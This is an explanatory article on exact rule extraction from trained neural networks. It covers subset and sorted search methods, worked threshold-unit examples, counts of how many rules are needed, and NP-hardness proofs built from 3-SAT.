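# Computational intractability and scaling failure in extracting rules from neural networks

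## What rule extraction tried to do

Rule extraction means producing symbolic if-then rules that describe how a trained neural network classifies its inputs. A network trained on patient records may separate the sick from the healthy accurately, but it stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers. A rule extractor takes that network and returns rules such as "if the patient has this symptom and lacks that one, the network predicts disease". Saito and Nakano published one of the first such methods in 1988. By 1995 there were enough methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to review them critically in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules*, where they warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some form of explanation.

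The most demanding version of the task is exact extraction, which requires a rule set that agrees with the network on every possible input.

### Why the weights are hard to read

Most of this research concerned feed-forward networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by weighted links. The input layer holds the features of a case, the output layer gives the predicted class, and one or more hidden layers lie between them. Each unit in a hidden or output layer multiplies every incoming activation by the weight of its link, adds up the products and adds a constant of its own, the bias:

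net input = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an + bias

A transfer function then turns the net input into the unit's output. The simplest unit, a threshold unit, outputs 1 when the net input exceeds zero and 0 otherwise. Networks of the 1990s mostly used a smooth approximation to this step, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−net)), because backpropagation, the standard training method, uses derivatives to adjust the weights.

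With one unit and five links, a reader can see what each weight does, but this gets harder as networks grow and gain hidden layers. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, pointed out that a typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases. Hidden units also combine features, so one feature may raise the output in some cases and lower it in others, and nobody can state its effect in isolation. The hidden units usually don't stand for anything a doctor or a biologist would recognise. A meaningful feature often appears only as a pattern of activation across many units, and each unit takes part in several patterns.

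### Why researchers wanted rules

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) called a trained network a "black box" and compared it to Fermat's comment that he had found a marvelous proof of his last theorem, which he did not write down. They argued that it is hard to trust a system to be reliable on real problems without understanding its decisions. Craven lists more reasons for extracting rules. Users in fields such as medical diagnosis want to check a model before they rely on it, or to have a single decision explained. Scientists hope to find unnoticed relationships in the data. Engineers can use a readable model to devise better input features or to correct an incomplete set of rules hand-written by experts.

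Some learning methods already produced rules directly, and decision trees were the most popular of these. Craven justified extracting rules from neural networks instead by arguing that networks predict better on some problems, citing several comparative studies from 1989 to 1991. Extraction was meant to keep the network's accuracy and add the readability of rules. This depended on the rules staying short, so Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, described the aim as "compact sets of symbolic rules".

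### A network with five inputs

Craven's thesis gives an example small enough to check by hand. A single threshold unit has five inputs, x1 to x5, each 1 for true or 0 for false. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9.

A literal is a true-or-false feature or its negation, such as "x2" or "not x5". An antecedent is a condition in the "if" part of a rule, and a conjunctive rule applies only when all its antecedents hold. Craven gives three conjunctive rules for when the unit outputs 1. One can verify each rule by fixing the inputs it mentions, setting all the others to their least favourable values, and checking whether the sum still exceeds zero.

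| Rule: output 1 if | Sum from the rule's conditions and the bias | Worst effect of the other inputs | Lowest possible total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 and x2 and x3 | 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5 | −4 (x5 true) | 1 |
| x1 and x2 and not x5 | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 | 0 (x3 false) | 1 |
| x1 and x3 and not x5 | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 | 0 (x2 false) | 1 |

All three rules are valid. They are also maximally general, meaning that removing any one condition makes the rule invalid (logicians call such a rule a prime implicant). For example, if "not x5" is dropped from the middle rule, the total can fall to 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3, and the unit switches off. Dropping x2 instead also allows −3, and dropping x1 allows −5. The same is true of the other two rules, which also become invalid if any condition is removed.

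When checking the middle rule in the thesis, Craven gives the joint contribution of x3 and x4 as between 0 and 6, but with weights of 4 and 0 it cannot exceed 4. Craven and Shavlik give the correct maximum of 4 in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, a manuscript that reuses the example. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the rule's validity depends only on the lower bound.

Are there any rules beyond these three? A little algebra settles it. Without x1 the sum can reach at most 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so x1 is indispensable. With x1 true, the sum so far is −3, and the unit switches on exactly when 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 exceeds 3. Since the left side moves in steps of 4, that means x2 + x3 − x5 must be at least 1. Adding 1 to both sides gives x2 + x3 + (1 − x5) ≥ 2, and (1 − x5) is just the value of "not x5". The whole behaviour of the unit therefore fits in one line:

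output 1 if x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}

Of the 32 possible inputs, 8 satisfy this condition, and the three conjunctive rules cover the same 8. Both descriptions are exact, but they use different rule languages. A list of conjunctive rules joined by "or" is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of its N conditions are true; the single line above combines x1 with a 2-of-3 condition. Towell and Shavlik noted that M-of-N rules lose no generality, because M = N gives a plain conjunction and M = 1 a plain "or". They turned to this form after noticing that it was often hidden in long lists of conjunctive rules.

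### Ways of getting the rules out

When a network has hidden layers, anyone extracting rules from it has to choose what the rules will describe. A local method, often called decompositional in the literature, extracts rules for one unit at a time and then combines them. Craven illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. The output is on if any hidden unit is on. Hidden unit h1 is on if x1 and x2 are true, h2 if x2, x3 and x4 are, and h3 if x5 is. Substituting these conditions into the output rule removes the hidden units and leaves a DNF over the inputs: (x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3 and x4) or x5.

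Local methods can search for rules more easily because the sign of a link's weight shows whether that input can push the unit on or off. But they must treat each hidden unit as a switch. Towell and Shavlik thought this was a mild assumption because a steeper logistic function makes units behave almost like step functions. Craven disagreed, arguing that hidden units in trained networks often use intermediate values. If he is right, a local method can misdescribe the network even when it describes every idealised switch perfectly.

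A global method extracts rules that link the network's inputs directly to its outputs. Some global methods use the network's weights to test candidate rules. Query-based methods, also called pedagogical methods, ignore the weights. They feed chosen inputs to the network, record the outputs, and learn a description of the network from these pairs. Craven's TREPAN algorithm builds decision trees this way.

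Researchers judge extracted rules by their fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a perfectly faithful rule set repeats all the network's mistakes. In practice, researchers estimate fidelity on a sample of test cases, so even a perfect score does not establish that the rules match the network on every input. A network with 30 true-or-false inputs has about a billion possible combinations of input values, and a test set of 1,000 cases covers roughly one in a million of them.

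Not everyone aimed for exact extraction. Craven defined the task as finding a comprehensible description that "closely approximates" the network's behaviour. In the stricter wording of an earlier conference paper on TREPAN, *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, the description should classify instances in the same way as the network. Proofs and counts about exact extraction apply directly to the stricter goal, but a separate argument is needed to show whether they also apply to close approximation.

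### Search cost, problem hardness and answer length

Craven distinguished two ways a method could fail to scale. Its running time might grow too fast, or its rule sets might. If the running time grows too fast, this may be because the problem is hard for every algorithm, not just the one in use.

How long a search takes depends on the algorithm. Computer scientists usually ask whether the number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the problem (like n²or n³) or exponentially (like 2ⁿ, which doubles with every added input). A program that checks a rule set by trying every input needs 32 trials for five inputs and about a billion for 30. For 60 inputs, it would run for more than 36 years at a billion trials a second, while a method that needs n² steps would finish after 3,600. The running time of subset methods, which search for every set of incoming links whose weights suffice to switch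 a unit on, also grows exponentially with the number of links. But a different method may avoid the search. The algebra above found the exact description of Craven's unit without trying any combinations.

A problem can also be hard in itself. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that the difficulty of computing a function is intrinsic to the function. The standard way to express this starts from NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The online textbook OpenDSA defines a problem as NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would therefore yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's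 *Computational Complexity Theory*, the conjecture that none exists is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

A single counterexample can prove that an extracted rule is false. For example, the input with x1, x2 and x5 true and x3 false gives −3, which refutes the claim that Craven's unit outputs 1 whenever x1 and x2 are true. There is no such obvious short proof that a rule holds, because the rule is a claim about all inputs. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs make up the class co-NP, while in NP it is the "yes" answers that have them. The hardest problems in co-NP are called co-NP-complete. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proved that deciding whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete, both for networks of threshold units with true-or-false inputs and for networks of the rectified linear units (ReLU) common today.

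Checking a conjunctive rule against a single threshold unit is easy, as the table shows, because it only requires setting each free input to its worst value and summing the weighted inputs. In a network with hidden layers, an input may have no fixed worst value, because it can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another.

These hardness results concern the worst case, so they leave open whether the networks that training produces are among the hard ones. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* observe that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of difficulty, unless one can make fairly specific assumptions about the likely inputs. Anyone who sets the proofs aside should therefore be able to explain why trained networks would be easier than the worst case.

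Answer length is a separate problem, because it would remain even if the search took no time. A unit that switches on when at least 5 of 10 conditions hold needs 252 conjunctive rules, one for each choice of five conditions, and none of them is redundant. An M-of-N rule states the same condition in one line. Length therefore depends on the rule language as well as the network, and a richer language can sometimes remove the problem. Where it cannot, any algorithm needs at least as much time as it takes to write down the answer, whether or not P equals NP.

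### The historical question

Exact extraction ran into all of these limits, and the research had faded by the 2000s, though it did not stop. Wurm refers to a great number of extraction algorithms over three decades. The mathematical limits may not fully explain the decline. Researchers may equally have moved on because neural networks went out of favour, or because approximate rules were good enough for their purposes.

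Each kind of available evidence has limits. A combinatorial count is certain, but it covers only one search procedure or one rule language. A hardness proof covers every algorithm, but only for the worst networks. Experiments used real trained networks, but only a few at a time and on the computers of their day. Later tests on faster machines can show whether a method failed because of inadequate hardware. The researchers' own explanations are the most direct evidence of their motives, but many of the critics were introducing a replacement. Towell and Shavlik openly called the subset algorithm they compared against a "straw man", though they added that such algorithms were the state of the art in the published literature. Publication counts can date the decline but not explain it, because intractability, a change of fashion and the arrival of better alternatives would all produce the same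 falling curve.

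## How many rules must be searched and how many must be written

The combinatorial evidence about exact extraction comes from counting both the candidate rules a search may have to examine and the rules the finished description must contain.

### Counting the candidates

A search for every conjunctive rule for one class of a network with n true-or-false inputs has 3ⁿ candidates, as Craven points out. Each input can appear in a rule as it stands, appear negated or not appear at all. Five inputs give 243 candidates, ten give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

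Most search programs can stop at the first solution, but exact extraction has to continue until it has found enough rules to cover every case. Craven arranges the candidates in a graph, with the empty rule at the top and one more condition at each step down. Several paths can lead to the same rule, since "x1 and x2" lies below both "x1" and "x2". Fixing an order for the inputs removes the duplicates and leaves a tree, but the tree still contains all 3ⁿ candidates.

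An obvious remedy is to look only for short rules. There are C(n,i) ways to choose i inputs out of n, and 2ⁱ ways to decide which of them to negate, so the number of rules with at most k conditions is

C(n,0)·2⁰ + C(n,1)·2¹ + … + C(n,k)·2ᵏ

(Craven's thesis has k instead of i inside this sum, evidently by mistake.) For a fixed k, the total grows polynomially with n, roughly as nᵏ. But it grows exponentially with k, and nobody knows in advance how many conditions the valid rules will need.

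One of Towell and Shavlik's test problems was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Each example was a sequence of 57 DNA letters, and each position had four input units, one for each possible letter, making 228 binary inputs. These inputs allow about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸ conjunctive rules. Limiting the rules to five conditions leaves about 1.6 × 10¹¹, which would take five years to examine at a thousand a second.

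That figure treats the 228 inputs as independent, although each position holds exactly one letter. If the rules may only name letters that must be present, with at most one per position, about 4.4 billion candidates remain, which would take 51 days at the same speed. But five conditions are too few for this problem, because the hand-written rules that Towell and Shavlik started from include one that names six letters and another that names 17. Raising the limit from five to six conditions multiplies the count for 228 independent inputs by about 75.

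Local methods search a smaller space because, as long as all activations lie between 0 and 1, the sign of each weight determines whether an input raises or lowers the unit's total input. In the five-input unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and bias −9, the condition "not x1" can never help switch the unit on. Each input therefore has only one useful form, which a rule either includes or leaves out, and the number of candidates falls to 2ⁿ. For twenty inputs, that is about a million instead of 3.5 billion.

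Each link added to a hidden unit doubles the number of subsets of links to search, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more links in the same time (2¹⁰ is 1,024). A hidden unit with links from all 228 promoter inputs would have about 4 × 10⁶⁸ subsets.

### The subset method step by step

Subset methods search this smaller space. The conference paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, also by Towell and Shavlik, presents exhaustive search over the subsets of a unit's links as the simplest method of extracting rules. A basic version first checks whether any single link is enough to exceed the unit's threshold (its negated bias), whatever the values of the other inputs. It then tries pairs, triples and so on until it has tested every subset. Finally, it deletes each rule already covered by a more general one.

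Towell and Shavlik illustrate this with a unit A that has equally weighted links from B, C and D and a link from E with the opposite weight. The unit switches on when at least three of the conditions B, C, D and "not E" hold. The search finds five rules, four with three conditions each and one with all four. The rule with all four is redundant, so four rules remain.

Their own program, SUBSET, treats positive and negative links separately and limits how many sets of each kind it collects. For every hidden and output unit it works as follows:

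1. Among the positively weighted links, find up to β_p sets whose weights add up to more than the threshold.
2. For each such set P, work out by how much it exceeds the threshold. Among the negatively weighted links, find up to β_n minimal sets that outweigh this excess, since any one of them would switch the unit off again.
3. Introduce a new term Z for the set P. For each negative set N, write "if N then Z". Then write "if P and not Z then the unit is on".

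Each positive set thus produces at most 1 + β_n rules, and each unit at most β_p·(1 + β_n).

On the five-input unit the threshold is 9, and three sets of positive links exceed it: {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, which each total 10, and {x1, x2, x3}, which totals 14. Each pair exceeds the threshold by only 1, so x5, with its weight of −4, can switch the unit off again, but the triple exceeds it by 5, which is more than x5 can cancel. SUBSET would therefore write one "on" rule for each positive set and two auxiliary rules for x5. These five rules are equivalent to the three conjunctive rules Craven gives for the unit.

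After the first step, the triple looks redundant because it contains both pairs. A program that discarded it would lose a rule, because only the triple guarantees that the unit is on when x5 is true.

If β_p is too small, the rules miss inputs that turn the unit on. For example, if β_p is 2 and the program keeps only the pairs, its rules miss the two inputs (out of 32) in which x1, x2, x3 and x5 are all true. A β_n that is too small makes the rules apply when the unit is off. Without room for the negative set {x5}, the program would conclude that x1 and x2 are always enough to turn the unit on, which is false when x5 is true and x3 is false.

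Towell and Shavlik chose limits that gave rule sets of a reasonable size, and noted that reproducing the network more accurately usually takes many more rules. They thought that without limits, the method could exactly reproduce only simple networks on small problems.

### Earlier versions and their depth limits

The earlier programs limited the number of conditions per rule instead of the number of sets. Towell and Shavlik regarded Saito and Nakano's 1988 method as fundamentally similar to their SUBSET, although Craven classes it as a global method because it tests its rules on the whole network. Saito and Nakano set one maximum for the positive conditions in a rule and another for the negated ones. They also considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. If no training example had both x1 and x2 true, the program never examined "x1 and x2" or any longer rule containing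 it.

The second restriction can greatly reduce the search. The promoter problem had 106 examples, each containing about 4.6 million combinations of at most five letters. A search restricted to these combinations would examine at most 489 million candidates, about a ninth of the 4.4 billion above. But exact extraction also has to cover combinations that never occurred in training.

Saito and Nakano's test could also accept an incorrect rule. According to Craven, their program first set the rule's positive conditions to 1 and every other input to 0, and checked that the network predicted the class. It then set the negated conditions to 1 as well and checked that the network no longer predicted the class. If the true rule is "x1 and not x2 and not x3 and not x4" but the program allows only two negated conditions, it can accept "x1 and not x2 and not x3", because both trials leave x4 at 0 and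 so don't test whether x4 matters.

*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) presented the KT algorithm, which searches for rules in single-layer and multi-layer networks, and tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. The algorithm looks for both confirming rules and disconfirming rules, which give conditions that rule a conclusion out. For the five-input unit, "output 0 if not x1" is a disconfirming rule. Fu describes the algorithm as efficient, but Craven notes that it, too, kept the search manageable by limiting its depth. Stephen Gallant's methods also limited search depth to keep the search manageable, although his test for global rules accepted only valid ones.

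Towell and Shavlik objected that a search depth suited to one problem may be wrong for another. Judging by the hand-written rules for one of their real problems, even the lowest safe depth limit could require checking more than 100,000 sets. They therefore preferred to limit the number of rules. Either limit makes the search feasible by allowing it to miss rules, so finishing quickly under such a limit does not show that exact extraction is quick.

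### What sorting the weights saves

A search can also skip some combinations of links without missing any rules. If the strongest link cannot switch a unit on by itself, no other single link can, so the program doesn't need to try the others. The same reasoning applies to larger sets once the program has sorted the links by weight.

Sethi and Yoo's patent, *System for converting neural network to rule-based expert system*, explains how to do this systematically. The method first replaces each negatively weighted input with its negation, so that all weights become positive, and adjusts the threshold to match. It then sorts the inputs from largest weight to smallest and decides in turn whether to include each one. It stops following a branch when the inputs chosen so far are sufficient, because adding more would only produce redundant rules, or when adding all the remaining inputs would still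 not reach the threshold.

Their example has four inputs with weights 2, 2, −1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5. After the conversion, x1, x2 and "not x4" have weight 2, "not x3" has weight 1, and the threshold is 3.5. The sum for x1 and x2 is 4, which is enough, so the program records a rule and turns back. If it includes x1 but leaves out x2 and "not x4", the most it can reach is 2 + 1 = 3, so it abandons that branch too. The complete search ends in three rules and three dead ends, without listing all 16 combinations of the four inputs:

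output 1 if (x1 and x2) or (x1 and not x4) or (x2 and not x4)

Craven reports a result that the same two researchers published in 1994 on how far such a search can grow. The number of nodes it visits is at most proportional to

√(2n/π) · 2ⁿ/n

This expression is the growth rate of the central binomial coefficient C(n, n/2), the number of ways to choose half of n items. Stirling's formula approximates n! as √(2πn)·(n/e)ⁿ, and substituting this into n!/((n/2)!)² gives

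C(n, n/2) ≈ √(2πn)·(n/e)ⁿ / (πn·(n/2e)ⁿ) = 2ⁿ·√(2/(πn))

The two expressions are identical because √(2n/π)/n equals √(2/(πn)). For n = 20, the formula gives about 187,000, while the exact value of C(20,10) is 184,756.

The bound is smaller than the full count of 2ⁿ subsets by a factor of √(πn/2). This factor is only about 5.6 for twenty inputs and 12.5 for a hundred, so the worst case is still exponential with sorting.

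The central binomial coefficient also limits how many maximally general rules a single unit can have. No such rule contains all the conditions of another, because the longer rule would then have unnecessary conditions. Sperner's theorem (1928) states that a collection of subsets of n items in which no subset contains another has at most C(n, n/2) members, with n/2 rounded down if n is odd.

The bound can be proved by adding the n items one at a time in some order. The growing set can equal at most one member of the collection, because any later match would contain the earlier one. A member with k items appears in a fraction 1/C(n,k) of all orders, and this fraction is never smaller than 1/C(n, n/2). The fractions for all members sum to at most 1, so the collection has at most C(n, n/2) members.

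In the worst case, the sorted search takes about as long as writing down the longest possible answer, so no program that lists all the rules can be faster by more than a constant factor.

In *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger measured how a similar search behaves outside the worst case. They generated random threshold units with up to twenty inputs and counted the nodes their program visited. It needed only a small part of the search tree, but the number of visited nodes still appeared to grow exponentially. This did not surprise them, because the number of rules also grew exponentially. An improved version visited about four nodes for every rule it found, and this ratio seemed to stay constant as the number of inputs increased. On random units of this size, very little of the search was wasted, and it grew almost entirely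 because there were more rules to find.

### How long the answer has to be

A unit with twenty inputs, each with weight 1, and a bias of −9.5 switches on when at least ten inputs are on. Each choice of ten inputs gives a maximally general rule, because nine are never enough. There are C(20,10) = 184,756 such rules, the most that Sperner's theorem allows. Bader and colleagues use the same kind of unit, with equal weights, to show that their method takes exponential time in the worst case.

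No smaller set of conjunctive rules can describe this unit. Consider an input in which exactly ten features are on. A valid rule that covers this input must require all ten, because otherwise switching off a feature that the rule doesn't mention would turn the unit off while the rule still applied. The rule therefore covers no other input with exactly ten features on. There are 184,756 such inputs, so at least that many rules are needed, although 21 numbers describe the unit completely.

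Parity needs even more rules. A network computes parity if its output is on exactly when an odd number of its inputs are on. Changing any single input always changes the answer, so a valid rule has to mention all n inputs, and it then covers just one case. Half of the 2ⁿ possible inputs have an odd number of features on, which makes 2^(n−1) rules. For three inputs there are four of them:

- x1 and not x2 and not x3
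- not x1 and x2 and not x3
- not x1 and not x2 and x3
- x1 and x2 and x3

For twenty inputs there are 524,288, each with twenty conditions.

A single threshold unit cannot compute parity, but a small network with one hidden unit per input can. The first hidden unit switches on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the odd-numbered hidden units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. If five inputs are on, the first five hidden units are on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1; with six inputs on, it is 0. With a bias of −0.5, the output unit switches on only when an odd number of inputs are on. For n inputs, the network has (n+1)² weights and biases, which is 441 for twenty inputs.

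| Inputs | All conjunctive rules (3ⁿ) | Candidates for one unit (2ⁿ) | Most rules that one unit can need | Rules needed for parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 252 | 512 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.05 million | 184,756 | 524,288 |
| 30 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 billion | 155 million | 537 million |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 trillion | 138 billion | 550 billion |

The last two columns apply to any algorithm that writes its answer as conjunctive rules over the inputs, however fast it runs.

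In a network with hidden layers, the list of rules can become long even if every unit has only a few. For example, a network might have ten hidden units, each with four inputs of its own and each on when at least two of those inputs are on. Each hidden unit then needs C(4,2) = 6 conjunctive rules. If the output unit is on only when all ten hidden units are on, 61 rules describe the network unit by unit, six for each hidden unit and one for the output. Rewriting the output rule in terms of inputs alone requires a separate rule for every way of choosing one of the six rules for each hidden unit, which gives 6¹⁰ rules, or about 60 million.

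Leaving the hidden units in the description may therefore be better, but the 61 rules are useful only to someone who can interpret the hidden units.

Substitution can also shorten a description. In a small example from Bader and colleagues, a network with two inputs and two outputs, substitution reduces the rules for one output to "exactly one of the inputs is on" and shows that the other output is always on. Craven observed that the rule sets produced by local methods tend to grow with the size of the network, even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated. A network with a long unit-by-unit description may therefore still have a short description of its overall behaviour.

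### How the rule language changes the count

In the language of M-of-N rules, the 184,756 rules for the twenty-input unit become one: "at least 10 of these 20". Towell and Shavlik give an example in which one can compare three languages. Their rule concludes A if

10.0 < 5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z)

Two conditions from the first group are enough, because they give 10.2. One from the first group and two from the second give 12.1, but one from each give only 8.6. All three from the second group give 10.5. The weighted rule is therefore equivalent to three rules with simple thresholds, and each of these stands for several conjunctions:

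| Rule: A if | Number of conjunctions |
| --- | --- |
| at least 2 of {B, C, D, E} | C(4,2) = 6 |
| at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z} | 4 × C(3,2) = 12 |
| X and Y and Z | 1 |
| Total | 19 |

All 19 conjunctions are maximally general, and none is redundant. The same behaviour can therefore be written exactly as one rule, three rules or 19.

The shortest version isn't necessarily the easiest to read, since someone using the weighted rule has to do arithmetic. Towell and Shavlik devised this example for the MofN algorithm, which replaces a weighted rule with simpler ones only if five or fewer are enough. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer objected to the weighted rules that remained, doubting that they were completely symbolic. They quoted one from the promoter problem that adds up matches to seven DNA patterns, each group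 with its own weight.

If weighted rules count as rules, every threshold unit can be described briefly and exactly by copying out its weights and bias, but the reader would understand the network no better than before. Towell and Shavlik recognized this difficulty and described a main problem of rule extraction as keeping errors low "without simply rewriting the network as a set of rules".

M-of-N rules can also shorten the description of parity. Parity on twenty inputs takes ten clauses of the form "at least 1 but not at least 2, or at least 3 but not at least 4", and so on. Alexander and Mozer extracted a similar description from a network trained on one of the MONK's problems, a set of artificial tests for learning programs. In this problem, the answer is "yes" if exactly two of six attributes have their first value. Expressing this with conjunctive rules over the six conditions takes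 C(6,2) = 15 rules with six conditions each. Their program expressed it as "at least 2 but not at least 3", using one M-of-N rule for each of two hidden units.

However, a richer rule language gives the search more candidates. Alexander and Mozer counted the possible M-of-N rules for a unit with k inputs. Each rule uses m of the inputs, any of which may be negated, and requires at least a set number of them, from 1 to m, to hold. Summing m·2ᵐ·C(k,m) over all m gives 2k·3^(k−1) rules, which is 393,660 for ten inputs. For twenty inputs, there are more than 46 billion M-of-N rules, compared with 3.5 billion conjunctive rules.

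Using the unit's weights reduces these totals to 30 and 110 candidates, provided the inputs take the values −1 and 1. For each m, the program needs to consider only the m inputs with the largest weights. It then returns the M-of-N rule whose idealised weights are closest to the unit's. This rule may disagree with the unit on some inputs, so the totals of 30 and 110 apply to finding the best match in a limited language, an easier task than exact extraction.

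Grouping features can shorten a description too. Sethi and Yoo trained a single unit to diagnose lupus, for which the standard criterion was at least four of 11 symptoms and test results. Stating that criterion exactly would take C(11,4) = 330 conjunctive rules. The trained unit, which had unequal weights, was described by 125. They then trained a second unit on four features, two of which counted how many criteria the patient met in a group of four and in a group of five. Its description had seven terms, one of which required at least three of the criteria in the group of four. The second unit diagnosed the test patients as well as the first.

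### Which networks are the bad cases

Some networks, such as those that compute majority or parity, have no short description as conjunctive rules. Neither these examples nor the number of inputs alone shows how often training produces such networks.

Suppose a unit has twenty inputs with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 524,288. The inputs then behave like the digits of a binary number, and the unit checks whether this number is larger than the threshold. To be larger, the number must have a 1 at some digit where the threshold has a 0, and a 1 at every higher digit where the threshold has a 1. Each digit where the threshold has a 0 gives at most one rule, so the unit never needs more than twenty rules. A unit of the same size with equal weights can need 184,756.

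The way training distributes the weights therefore matters. Towell and Shavlik found that the weights in their trained networks tended to form loose clusters. They had also noticed M-of-N conditions in long rule lists. Together, these findings suggest units that resemble the majority example. But these networks were unusual because Towell and Shavlik had set their initial weights from hand-written rules. Craven explains that the weights were well clustered before training and stayed fairly clustered afterwards. Networks that start from random weights may behave differently.

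Bader and colleagues found that the number of rules also grew exponentially for units with random weights, which suggests that long lists don't require exactly equal weights. Trained units may have fewer rules, though, because training may leave many links so weak that they never affect the output. If only eight of a unit's 228 links matter, the unit has at most C(8,4) = 70 maximally general rules.

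The trained lupus unit has 125 rules, well below the 330 for the medical criterion and the maximum of 462 for a unit with 11 inputs. This is only one small unit, trained on simulated patients. Even 125 rules are a lot to read for a diagnosis that doctors can state in a sentence.

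## Proofs that extracting and checking rules is NP-hard

The counts so far don't settle whether a better algorithm could quickly extract rules from networks whose descriptions happen to be short. Hardness proofs address that question, usually by building a network that encodes a problem already known to be hard. A fast way to extract or check rules for such networks could then be used to solve the hard problem quickly.

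### Turning a logical formula into a network

The usual choice is 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each with three literals joined by "or". The question is whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes all the clauses true at once. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP itself. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, illustrate a proof of this kind with a formula of three clauses:

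(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or not x3) and (not x2 or x3 or x4)

They translate it into a network of ReLU units, but threshold units make the translation simpler. Each clause becomes a hidden unit that counts the clause's true literals and switches on if there is at least one. A plain literal gets weight 1, while a negated literal gets weight −1 and adds 1 to the bias, because "not x" equals 1 − x. Subtracting 0.5 from the bias puts the switching point between zero and one true literals. The output unit switches on only if all three hidden units are on.

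| Unit | Switches on when | Net input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | x1 or x2 or x3 | x1 + x2 + x3 − 0.5 |
| h2 | not x1 or x2 or not x3 | −x1 + x2 − x3 + 1.5 |
| h3 | not x2 or x3 or x4 | −x2 + x3 + x4 + 0.5 |
| Output | h1 and h2 and h3 | h1 + h2 + h3 − 2.5 |

If only x1 and x3 are true, the hidden units receive 1.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The second hidden unit stays off, so the output unit receives 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and also stays off. If only x2 and x3 are true, the hidden units receive 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so all three switch on, and so does the output unit. The network outputs 1 for exactly the 10 of 16 input combinations that satisfy the formula.

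The rule "the output is always 0" is as simple as a conjunctive rule can be, because it has no conditions. It is false for this network, whose output is not 0 when x2 and x3 are true. For a network built in the same way from any other formula, the rule holds exactly when no assignment satisfies that formula. The network can be built quickly, since a formula with n variables and m clauses needs only m hidden units and m(n + 2) + 1 weights and biases. A fast program for checking this one rule could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, and checking the rule is co-NP-hard.

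A clause with three different variables excludes only one-eighth of all assignments, so a formula with three such clauses always has a solution, and one without a solution needs at least eight. The smallest has three variables and eight clauses, one for each combination of negated and unnegated variables. In the corresponding network, every input switches off exactly one of the eight hidden units. The output unit always receives 7 − 7.5 = −0.5, so the rule "always 0" is true. But each hidden unit is on for seven of the eight inputs, and nobody could infer the rule by looking at one unit at a time.

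### From checking to extracting

The same networks show that extraction is hard. Suppose a program writes an exact list of conjunctive rules for output 1. Self-contradictory rules, such as "x1 and not x1", are easy to delete. After that, the list contains at least one rule exactly when the formula has a solution, so checking whether the list is empty solves the 3-SAT problem. This argument works for any exact list, including the shortest, so extraction is NP-hard whether or not the list has to be the shortest.

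This obstacle is different from the exponential length of some answers, because the correct answer for a formula without a solution contains no rules. If a program's running time were polynomial in the combined size of the network and the answer, one could run it for the longest it could take to return an empty list. If it had not finished by then, the formula would have a solution. This would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so unless P equals NP, exact extraction can be slow even when the answer is short.

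The proof does depend on which class the rules describe. Rules for output 0 are easy to find in these networks, since the output is off whenever a clause fails. In the example there are three:

- not x1 and not x2 and not x3
- x1 and not x2 and x3
- x2 and not x3 and not x4

These three rules, plus "otherwise the output is 1", describe the network exactly. This construction therefore does not prove that extraction is hard for an extractor that can choose which class to describe. It still proves hardness if the extractor must find the shortest list, because the shortest list for output 0 is a single rule without conditions if and only if the formula has no solution.

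Adding an input z and a second hidden layer makes it possible to tell from either list of rules, the one for output 1 or the one for output 0, whether the formula has a solution. The network outputs 1 if z is true and the formula is satisfied, or if z is false and the formula is not satisfied. A rule for output 1 that allows z to be true therefore exists only if the formula has a solution, and the same holds for a rule for output 0 that allows z to be false.

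### Golea's result and the comparison with learning from data

*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) attributes an NP-hardness result to *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996), a paper from a workshop on rule extraction in Brighton. According to Zhou's one-sentence summary, extracting rules from trained networks and learning rules directly from data are both NP-hard in many cases.

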